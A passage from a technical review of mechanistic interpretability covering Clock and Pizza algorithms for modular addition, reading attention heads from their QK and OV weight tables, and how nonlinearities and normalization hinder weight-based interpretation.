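$$\frac{(\overline{CP})^2}{\overline{C^2}\;\overline{P^2}} = \frac{(1/\pi)^2}{(1/2)(1/4)} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81$$

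Each formula therefore explains about 81% of the variance in logits generated by the other. If a researcher fits only the Clock formula to a network's outputs and it explains around 80% of the variance, that doesn't confirm that the network uses the Clock. Nanda and colleagues obtained 95%, which is higher than an exact Pizza would give with fixed coefficients, but they didn't have the Pizza formula for comparison.

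Gradients and logits both come from running the network. Circle isolation edits the weights, but the researchers judged the result by the edited network's outputs. None of these measures tests whether the weights between the embedding and the logits carry out the steps of the proposed algorithm.

### A Pizza circuit in the weights

Zhong and colleagues did make that check for another network, which had no attention. The network added the two embeddings and passed the sum through two hidden layers. The researchers set out to explain it from "the actual weights in the model".

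They first found matching circles in the embedding and in the matrix that produces the logits. They then rewrote the first hidden layer's weights in terms of the embedding's circles, and the second's in terms of the output's circles. Most hidden dimensions had sizeable weights for only one circle, so the network was running several Pizza algorithms in parallel with little interference between them.

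For one circle, they wrote out the 44 hidden units whose weights exceeded 0.1, along with the weights that combine these units into one output direction. This gave an explicit function of a two-dimensional input. At the point on the unit circle with angle $t$, the function is approximately $8\cos(2t + 2)$. Multiplying $t$ by 2 gives the doubled angle that the Pizza needs, and adding 2 shifts the starting point. A real input is twice the midpoint of $E_a$ and $E_b$, so $t$ is $w_k(a+b)/2$, and the input's distance from the centre supplies the factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$.

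This comes close to deriving the explanation from the weights. A reader with the 44 rows of numbers could recalculate the curve, and an explanation in which this part of the network multiplied waves in $a$ and $b$ separately would fail, because the network adds the embeddings before doing anything else with them. One step still depended on running the network. The researchers treated the second hidden layer's ReLU as inactive because removing it left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss. The derivation also covers a network in which attention could never perform multiplication, and does not cover Model B, the supposed Clock.

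### Do Clock networks exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that networks like Model B don't run the Clock at all. Their argument concerns the inputs to the neurons of the first MLP layer, before the ReLU. They start from what they call a *simple neuron*, whose input is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ with the same frequency $f$:

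$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi f a}{p}$$

The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ set where each wave peaks, and they can differ from neuron to neuron. The theorem concerns a group of at least two simple neurons with the same frequency. It assumes that $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ follow the same probability distribution, which is plausible because $a + b = b + a$, and that the phases spread over a continuous range. Then, with probability 1, one of two things holds:

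- If the two phases of each neuron are equal, the inputs to the whole group depend on just two quantities, $\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b$. These are the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, doubled, and together they form a disc.
- Otherwise the inputs depend on four quantities, $\cos\theta_a$, $\sin\theta_a$, $\cos\theta_b$ and $\sin\theta_b$. These keep the two angles separate, and together they form a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

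The proof expands each cosine with the angle-addition formula and counts the remaining independent terms. Neither case allows the Clock's representation, in which attention computes the angle of $a + b$ before the MLP begins. But this follows almost directly from the definition of a simple neuron, which adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and contains no product of the two. The theorem settles the dispute only if real neurons are close to simple ones.

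The main evidence for that comes from an earlier paper by much of the same group. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) examined MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. As Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues summarize the result, sums of single waves fit the first-layer neurons best, and products of waves become necessary only in later layers. They contrast this with the products that Nanda and colleagues (2023) fitted to their neurons. The two findings may be compatible, though, because Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates product terms.

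With learned attention, however, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found some first-layer neurons whose input also includes a wave in the sum $a + b$, which does require multiplication. They describe attention as a weak nonlinearity that produces some of these terms but not enough for all the neurons of a frequency. So these networks do some Clock-like computation, and the disagreement is over how much it contributes.

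For a direct comparison, they downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. They examined one frequency group in each network. In both, the first-layer inputs formed a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each of four designs and estimated the neurons' phases. With constant or learned attention, most neurons had nearly equal phases. In MLPs that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added, the phases varied independently and the inputs formed a torus.

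The theorem strictly allows a disc only when the phases are exactly equal, not nearly equal. If a simple neuron's phases differ by an angle $\delta$, a share $\sin^2(\delta/2)$ of the variance in its input falls outside the disc. That share is about 1% when the phases differ by 11 degrees and averages half when they are fully independent. A disc that accounts for 99% of the variance is therefore consistent with phases that typically differ by about 11 degrees or less. The remaining 1% could still have a larger effect on the output than its variance suggests, because it could contain product terms that later layers amplify. Only ablating those terms would show whether the network needs them.

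### How equal phases produce a Pizza

The simple neuron also gives a cleaner way to state what separates the two algorithms. McCracken and colleagues define it through its weights, generalizing a form that others had used to construct such networks by hand. Let $w(a, N)$ be the combined weight from number $a$ to neuron $N$ through the embedding, and $w(N, c)$ the weight from the neuron to answer $c$. Then

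$$w(a, N) = \cos(w_f(a - s_A)), \quad w(b, N) = \cos(w_f(b - s_B)), \quad w(N, c) = \alpha\cos(w_f(c - s_A - s_B))$$

where $w_f = 2\pi f/p$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The neuron responds most strongly to $a = s_A$ and $b = s_B$, and it adds most to the logit of their sum. This is a definite claim about weights: the peak of the outgoing wave must be at the sum of the two incoming peaks.

Both logit formulas follow from this. Take many such neurons whose two peaks are a fixed distance $d = s_A - s_B$ apart and otherwise spread evenly round the circle, and ignore offsets. A standard identity for the sum of two cosines turns each neuron's input into

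$$2\cos\!\big(w_f(a + b - s_A - s_B)/2\big)\cos\!\big(w_f(a - b - d)/2\big)$$

The second cosine is the same for the whole group. After the ReLU, adding up what the neurons contribute to answer $c$ gives a logit proportional to

$$\big|\cos(w_f(a-b-d)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_f(a+b-c))$$

If $d = 0$ for every neuron, this is the Pizza formula. If $d$ takes all values equally often, the first factor averages to $2/\pi$ for every pair, which leaves the Clock formula. In the 12-hour example, neurons with $d = 0$ contribute nothing for the pair (11, 5), but neurons with $d = 6$ contribute the maximum. Real networks have a limited number of neurons and nonzero offsets, so they should match these formulas only approximately.

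So a network can produce Clock logits without an attention head that multiplies anything, and the side-by-side MLPs appear to do this. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the 2023 measures, those MLPs had the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance of a Clock, although they had no attention. These output-based measures fail to identify the mechanism because they depend on whether a neuron's two phases differ, whatever causes the difference.

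The older distinction is now mostly a matter of degree. On a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions, the phases of the two attention designs were only about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, while both were at least 0.17 from the side-by-side MLPs. But for gradient symmetricity, the two attention designs were about 0.78 apart, compared with 1.35 for the most different designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the two designs very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.78. A fairer conclusion might be that learned attention moves a network some way from the Pizza, and that none of the networks they examined has a first-layer representation in which the angles are already added.

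The researchers estimated the phases from activations, by finding either the input pair at which each neuron was most active or the centre of its activity. Without attention, they could have read the phases from the weights. The embedding goes into the first layer through matrix multiplications alone, so one can multiply the matrices, apply a Fourier transform to each neuron's row and find where the wave peaks. The same calculation works with constant attention, which only adds fixed linear maps. With learned attention, the design that the dispute is about, how strongly $a$ affects a neuron depends on both $a$ and $b$, so no single product of matrices gives the phase.

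### One algorithm or several?

McCracken and colleagues go further and treat the Clock, the Pizza and the MLP solutions as versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that certain remainders together determine a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each frequency in the network favours a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together leave only one answer. Their analysis implies that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with $p$, and the counts in trained networks fit a logarithmic curve well.

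At that level of detail, the Clock and the Pizza aren't rivals in Méloux and colleagues' sense. Predicting which inputs a network does poorly on still requires the finer description, because only the Pizza does poorly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

Other recent work still treats the two algorithms as distinct. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs on addition modulo 31 with many training methods. They report that every method that led to grokking produced the same Fourier computation, rather than the Pizza, the alternative described by Zhong and colleagues. They checked the frequencies in use, a trigonometric fit to the logits, and agreement across runs and training methods. Given the 81% overlap between the formulas, the fit to the logits is convincing only if it is well above that level or if the researchers also fitted the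 Pizza formula. Their result is plausible anyway, because their networks received the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found independent phases.

The same study shows that an algorithm can stay the same while its location in the network varies. Sager and colleagues used the outgoing weights to estimate how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer a network was effectively using. With standard training, the estimate was about 154. When they adjusted training so that every neuron received a learning signal of equal size, it rose to 254, and the networks still used the same Fourier computation.

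### Must each neuron have one frequency?

The analysis above assumes that each neuron settles on a single frequency. Most neurons in the networks that researchers have examined do, but training doesn't guarantee it. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) examines whether a neuron that is active at the start of training almost always ends up with all its weight variation in one frequency. The paper considers the smallest possible case, one ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay, which kept weights small in the other networks.

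Training does not always leave a neuron with a single frequency. Memana starts the neuron so that it responds to just one pair, (0, 0), and favours a wrong answer for it. Training reduces the response until the neuron is inactive on every input, after which its weights stop changing. The final weights are flat except for a spike at 0, which contains every frequency equally, so each frequency accounts for only $2/(p-1)$ of the variation, or about 3% when $p = 59$. Neurons that start close enough to this one also don't end up with a single frequency, so random initialization has a positive probability of producing this failure. In a second construction, which Memana developed with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, the neuron stays active and memorizes one entry of the table.

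Neither neuron can solve the task, and the proofs don't cover weight decay or Adam, the type of optimizer used to train most of the networks described here, so the counterexample doesn't undermine the Fourier reading of networks that have learned to add. But researchers still have to check each neuron's weights for a single frequency before relying on formulas that assume one. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, 79 of the 512 neurons fell short of their 85% threshold for a single-frequency fit.

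## What can be read from the weights of an attention head?

For each position in a text, an attention head computes how much to attend to every position so far, then adds information from those positions to the residual stream. A different product of weight matrices governs each step. In a very small model, researchers can expand both products into tables of words and read them without running the model. In larger models, the tables for what heads write still predict much of what they do, but the tables for where they attend are much less reliable.

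### Why only two products matter

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a *query* $q_i = W_Q x_i$ at the position it writes to (the destination), and a *key* $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a *value* $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position it can read from (the sources). These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 entries. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and the key:

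$$s_{ij} = q_i^\top k_j = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the result back into a vector as long as the stream:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

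These formulas leave out offsets, normalization and a fixed scaling of the scores.

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect the output only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Doubling every weight in $W_K$ and halving every weight in $W_Q$, for example, leaves every attention score unchanged. A claim about $W_{QK}$ can therefore be right or wrong, but an explanation that depends on the size of one entry of $W_K$ describes something that makes no difference to the network.

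Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Researchers can study the two separately because, with the attention pattern held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

### Tables of tokens

In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP, the stream that a head reads is just the embedding of each token, apart from information about position. The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one column per token. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row per token and turns the final stream into logits. Multiplying these in gives two tables with a row and a column for every token:

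$$\text{QK table} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad \text{OV table} = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Row $b$, column $a$ of the QK table is the score that destination token $b$ gives to source token $a$. Column $a$ of the OV table lists how much attending to $a$ adds to the logit of each possible next token.

Together the tables describe patterns of three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call *skip-trigrams*. For example, a head may attend from "in" (the destination) back to an earlier "keep" (the source) and make "mind" (the output) more likely, as in "keep … in mind". The effect of a skip-trigram is one number for the source and destination times another for the source and output, so a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many errors of this kind in their tables, without first having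 to guess which test sentence would reveal them.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so the tables are more like a database than a summary. QK entries are also comparable only within a row, because adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### A score for copying

Many of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined mostly copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. To detect this automatically, they used the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor by which it does so. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The copying score is

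$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, so it scores near 0. The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table, because reordering $W_U W_O W_V W_E$ as $W_V W_E W_U W_O$ keeps the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves a matrix of only about 64 by 64. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree by this measure.

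A high score is good evidence of copying but doesn't prove it. In these three small OV tables, each column is an input token:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$P$ has eigenvalues 3, 3 and 0, so it scores 6/6 = 1. It does copy, since each token raises its own logit by 2 and lowers the others by 1. $Q$ has eigenvalues 1 and 1 and also scores 1, but its second token adds 5 to the first token's logit and only 1 to its own, so a head with this table would favor the first token in response to the second. $R$ has the same eigenvalues as $Q$, and its second token lowers its own logit.

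The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so a positive score guarantees only that tokens raise their own logits on average. A stricter check is to count the columns in which the diagonal entry is the largest. This holds for all three columns of $P$, but for only one of the two columns in each of $Q$ and $R$.

### An induction head in the weights

With two layers, heads can use each other's output. A second-layer head reads the embeddings plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote, and that extra material can enter through its query, its key or its value. If it enters through the key, the score gains a term containing the product $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$, where the superscripts are layers. Elhage and colleagues measured the strength of this *K-composition* by

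$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert \; \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. They subtracted the value that random matrices would give. Similar formulas measure composition through the query and the value.

The best-known use of K-composition is the *induction head*, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again. A first-layer head that attends to the previous token copies information about "Aunt" into the stream at "Sally". At the second "Aunt", the query of a second-layer head matches this information, so the head attends to "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally".

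This account implies that the table $W_E^\top W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} W_E$ should match each token with itself, and that the OV table of the second-layer head should copy. Elhage and colleagues applied the eigenvalue score to both tables, and all the induction heads in their model scored near the top on both. This check isn't circular, even though they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, since the strength of a product doesn't determine the sign of its eigenvalues. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The two tables don't show that the first-layer head attends to the previous token, which the researchers saw in its attention patterns.

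The composition scores needed a correction because the researchers' software had reordered the matrices in each product to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the norm above. The corrected scores still support the main mechanism in the original two-step account, K-composition with the previous-token head. But two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens, which that account left out.

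### A head that suppresses copying

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tried to explain everything that one head in GPT-2 Small does. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head, L10H7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting from zero), attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

For their tables, they used the first MLP layer's output for each token in isolation, which they could compute for the whole vocabulary without any text. They couldn't use the plain embedding because GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer largely replaces it. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer even lowered the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

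For 84.70% of tokens in the resulting OV table, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most. The exceptions include many function words, such as "of" and "the". For the QK table, the researchers used each token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a prediction of that token. In 95.72% of rows, the key with the highest score was the same token. The match was much weaker when the researchers used the MLP-based embedding for the query as well. This suggests that the head isn't just matching similar vectors, which was a possibility because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

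They then tested the explanation on real text. When the head gave a source token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time, close to the rate expected from the OV table. They also removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect. By this measure, copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect. The same procedure preserved more than half the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none scored as high as L10H7.

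The 76.9% doesn't test the QK table, because the procedure kept the head's real attention weights and only discarded sources that the model wasn't already predicting. In an appendix, McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention using only the part of the residual stream along each source token's unembedding vector, as the QK table assumes. This recovered 25% of the head's effect. Adding the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised the figure to 61%. Another part of the stream influences where the head attends, and the researchers don't know what it represents. The QK table can therefore be right in 95.72% of its rows, which describe idealized inputs, and still miss most of what determines attention in practice.

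The tables can also help find heads. The researchers computed the QK table for every head in GPT-2 Medium, and two heads stood out. Both were among the three that most strongly oppose the right answer when the model has to identify a sentence's recipient.

### Reading the OV tables of whole models

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) scaled up the OV half of this approach to six language models with up to 70 billion parameters. They collected word pairs for 20 relations, such as country to capital, and computed the share of pairs for which a head's OV table puts the second word among the top outputs for the first. For most relations, "top" meant the first 10 tokens, or the first 25 in the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. A head counted as implementing a relation if this share was at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly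 by comparison with randomly initialized heads.

They tested whether the tables predict behaviour by giving the models prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checking whether each head's output promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads between the scores from the tables and the scores from the outputs was 0.85 for capitals. It was lower for some other relations, including companies and their products (0.49). For a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the prompt, which suggests that some heads do different things in different contexts.

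They then set the highest-scoring heads for a relation to zero, up to 150 heads in most models, and compared this with removing random heads. The table gives accuracies for Pythia 12B. The control tasks use other relations.

| Relation | Intact model | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before and after removing relation heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89%, 90% |
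| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95%, 88% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% | 83%, 79% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92%, 63% |

For capitals, this is strong evidence that the tables identify heads that matter for that task and contribute little to the control tasks. The comparative heads are less specialized, since removing them also damaged other tasks.

Elhelo and Geva also used the tables to identify every name-copying and capital head they checked from earlier circuit studies, plus 25 similar heads in GPT-2 Small and 46 in GPT-2 Medium that those studies hadn't reported. The extra heads may not take part in the circuits those studies described, because an OV table shows what a head would write if it attended to a token, but not whether it ever does.

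To avoid choosing relations in advance, they also listed the tokens that each head's OV product amplifies most, with the top outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers, but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, people who checked the results agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. Early heads may write information for later layers that doesn't correspond to any output token, which a table of tokens can't describe.

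### Replacing tokens with features

If the stream no longer holds plain tokens, researchers can build the tables from features instead. They usually get these from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, does this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 with about 16,000 features.

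Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the same idea to explain individual attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose feature $m$ has direction $f_m$ and strength $\alpha_m$ at the destination, and feature $n$ has direction $f_n$ and strength $\beta_n$ at the source. Then

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} \alpha_m \beta_n \, \big(f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n\big) + \text{terms for offsets and reconstruction error}$$

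The bracket is an entry in a QK table of features and is the same for every prompt, but the strengths depend on the prompt, so computing them requires running the model.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads, which they call *concordance heads*, attend from "yellow" back to "banana". Others, called *discordance heads*, attend from "red" back to "banana" when the prompt contains "red" instead. The banana–yellow pair raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the banana–red pair does the reverse. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones.

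They also found that the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. This result comes from the raw weights and doesn't depend on the autoencoder. It makes the explanation consistent with the weights, but only loosely, because any head that attends to similar things would tend to have positive eigenvalues. The more specific claim about bananas and colours depends on the features, which come from activations.

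Newer methods look for a smaller set of directions in the space where queries are compared with keys. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals that a model writes into tokens and that heads then use to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) splits the space into low-rank parts and finds some that correspond to categories of meaning. The second method works from covariances, so it needs data as well as weights.

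The value side can have a similar problem. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) split the weight matrices of Gemma-2-2B into simple input–output pairs and tested how well these accounted for what each layer writes. The raw value matrix failed their tests, but a map fitted to activations passed. This is weak evidence because they used one model and set their own passing thresholds, but it fits the algebra above, in which $W_V$ always acts together with attention and $W_O$.

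### Competing keys and changing distances

Even a perfect QK table gives only scores, and the attention a source gets depends on the scores of all the sources. Suppose a destination has two sources with scores 2 and 0. The first gets 88% of the attention. If a third source with a score of 4 appears, the first gets only 12%, although its own score and all the weights are the same. A reader therefore needs to know the rest of the text to predict where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter because they kept attention away from a position.

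Many recent models, including Llama, also use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position. If $R_{j-i}$ is the combined rotation for two positions, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{j-i} W_K\, x_j$$

Rotary encoding places a rotation between the query and key matrices, so the QK product is different for each distance between tokens. If a pair of entries rotates by one radian per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0), the pair contributes 1 to the score at distance zero, 0.54 at distance one and −0.42 at distance two. The same two tokens can therefore have a positive score at one distance and a negative score at the next. Other pairs rotate more slowly, which makes the full table of token scores change less abruptly, but a reader still has to specify which distance the table describes.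 Rotary encoding doesn't affect the OV product, which is one reason Elhelo and Geva could use the same method on models with different position encodings.

### One behaviour, many heads

Reading heads one at a time also assumes that a behaviour belongs to one head. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. To stop the model from repeating "Sally", they had to suppress the aunt-and-uncle features in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they kept the attention patterns of the other heads fixed, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads was enough. Other heads evidently compensate when some stop attending. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also finds redundant paths between heads in GPT-2, on the task of identifying a sentence's recipient.

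Copy suppression explains part of this compensation. On the recipient task, McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the right name to the output. L10H7 and a similar head then had less to suppress, and their weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads. The effect of removing a head can therefore understate its importance, even when researchers have read its OV table correctly.

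Someone who reads only one head can also miss a connection that the model has. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head's table may have a near-zero entry for a useful connection because another head already provides it. Adding up the OV tables of several heads is valid only if the heads attend to the same places in the same proportions, which their separate softmaxes don't guarantee. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the attention weights into pieces that typically span several heads, rather than treating the head as the basic unit.

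## Why do nonlinearities, normalization and superposition obstruct the reading?

An attention head's OV table is easy to compute because, with the attention pattern held fixed, the head only multiplies matrices. Most of a transformer is harder to read from its weights. MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to every neuron, normalization layers rescale the residual stream before each block uses it, and the model stores more properties in the stream than the stream has dimensions. As a result, a weight's size doesn't reliably show how much it affects what the model does, and even a large weight may have no effect.

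### A ReLU layer is many matrices

Take an MLP layer with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = 3h_1 - 2h_2$$

Multiplying the two weight matrices gives $y = x_1 + 5x_2$. That formula is right only for inputs that turn both neurons on, which make up a quarter of the plane.

| Neurons that are on | Inputs | Output | Effect of raising $x_1$ by 1 |
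|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $x_1 > \lvert x_2 \rvert$ | $x_1 + 5x_2$ | +1 |
| Only $h_1$ | $x_2 > \lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $3x_1 + 3x_2$ | +3 |
| Only $h_2$ | $x_2 < -\lvert x_1 \rvert$ | $-2x_1 + 2x_2$ | −2 |
| Neither | $x_1 < -\lvert x_2 \rvert$ | 0 | 0 |

So even the sign of the connection from $x_1$ to $y$ depends on the input. In general, leaving out offsets, a ReLU layer computes

$$y = W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, x$$

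where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Anyone with the weights can look up $W_{\text{out}}$ and $W_{\text{in}}$, but $D(x)$ depends on the input.

The reading is exact for any one pattern of active neurons. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, and that the network is linear inside it. The number of regions is the obstacle, because a network with $N$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^N$ patterns. For 1,024 neurons, that number has 309 digits. Many of those patterns may never occur, but we can't tell from the weights which ones occur on real text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) proposes studying groups of these regions as units, and predicts that their boundaries follow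 boundaries in meaning.

GPT-2 and many other language models use GELU, a smoother function without separate "on" and "off" states. Its slope is about −0.08 when a neuron's input is −1, 0.5 when it is 0 and 1.08 when it is 1. For small changes, these slopes are the diagonal entries of $D(x)$. They vary continuously, so there isn't even a finite list of matrices to read.

None of this makes an MLP layer unreadable in principle. Zhong and colleagues could derive what 44 ReLU units did in their modular-addition network because the input had only two dimensions, which let them work out the whole curve. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small, by contrast, has 768 dimensions. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), researchers have historically treated MLPs as irreducible for this reason. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*,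 add that methods which extract features from hidden activations generally can't explain how the MLP's weights construct them. The main workarounds are to replace the layer with something easier to read or to train the model with a different kind of layer.

### What folds into the weights and what doesn't

Nearly all language models also normalize the residual stream before each attention or MLP block reads it, and once more before the unembedding. The original version, LayerNorm, takes a stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries and computes

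$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. A common variant, RMSNorm, leaves out $\mu$ and $\beta$.

Most of this is harmless. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, multiplying by $\gamma$ is a diagonal matrix, and $\beta$ is a fixed offset. If the next step multiplies by a matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$, one can absorb all three into new weights:

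$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, W' x + b', \qquad W' = W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\Big), \qquad b' = b + W\beta$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Only the division by $\sigma(x)$ remains, and it depends on every entry of the stream. For example, RMSNorm with $\gamma = 1$ turns (3, 0) into (1.41, 0) but (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Changing the second entry from 0 to 4 shrinks the first output by 40%, although no weight connects the two entries.

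The effect of $\sigma$ depends on which component receives the normalized stream. At the unembedding, $\sigma$ divides all the logits by the same number, so apart from the offset it changes the model's confidence but not its ranking of the possible next tokens. An MLP neuron with folded weights $w'$ and offset $b'$ turns on when $w' \cdot x > -b'\sigma(x)$, so its threshold changes with the size of the stream. In attention, each source position has its own $\sigma$. If a QK table gives two sources scores of 6 and 4 before normalization, and their values of $\sigma$ are 3 and 1, the scores become 2 and 4 and the head attends more to the second source.

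Researchers usually deal with this by treating $\sigma$ as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, they compared the usual estimate of its direct effect on the logits, which keeps $\sigma$ at its original value, with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalizing again. The estimates were off by 49% of the average size of the true effect.

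The same study also describes an effect that a reader of the weights would miss. A few "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP layer write large vectors into the stream but shift all the logits by about the same amount. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so from the weights alone these neurons seem to do almost nothing. But by making the stream larger, they can raise $\sigma$, which shrinks the differences between logits and makes the model less confident. Replacing their activations with averages made the model's predictions worse.

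### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

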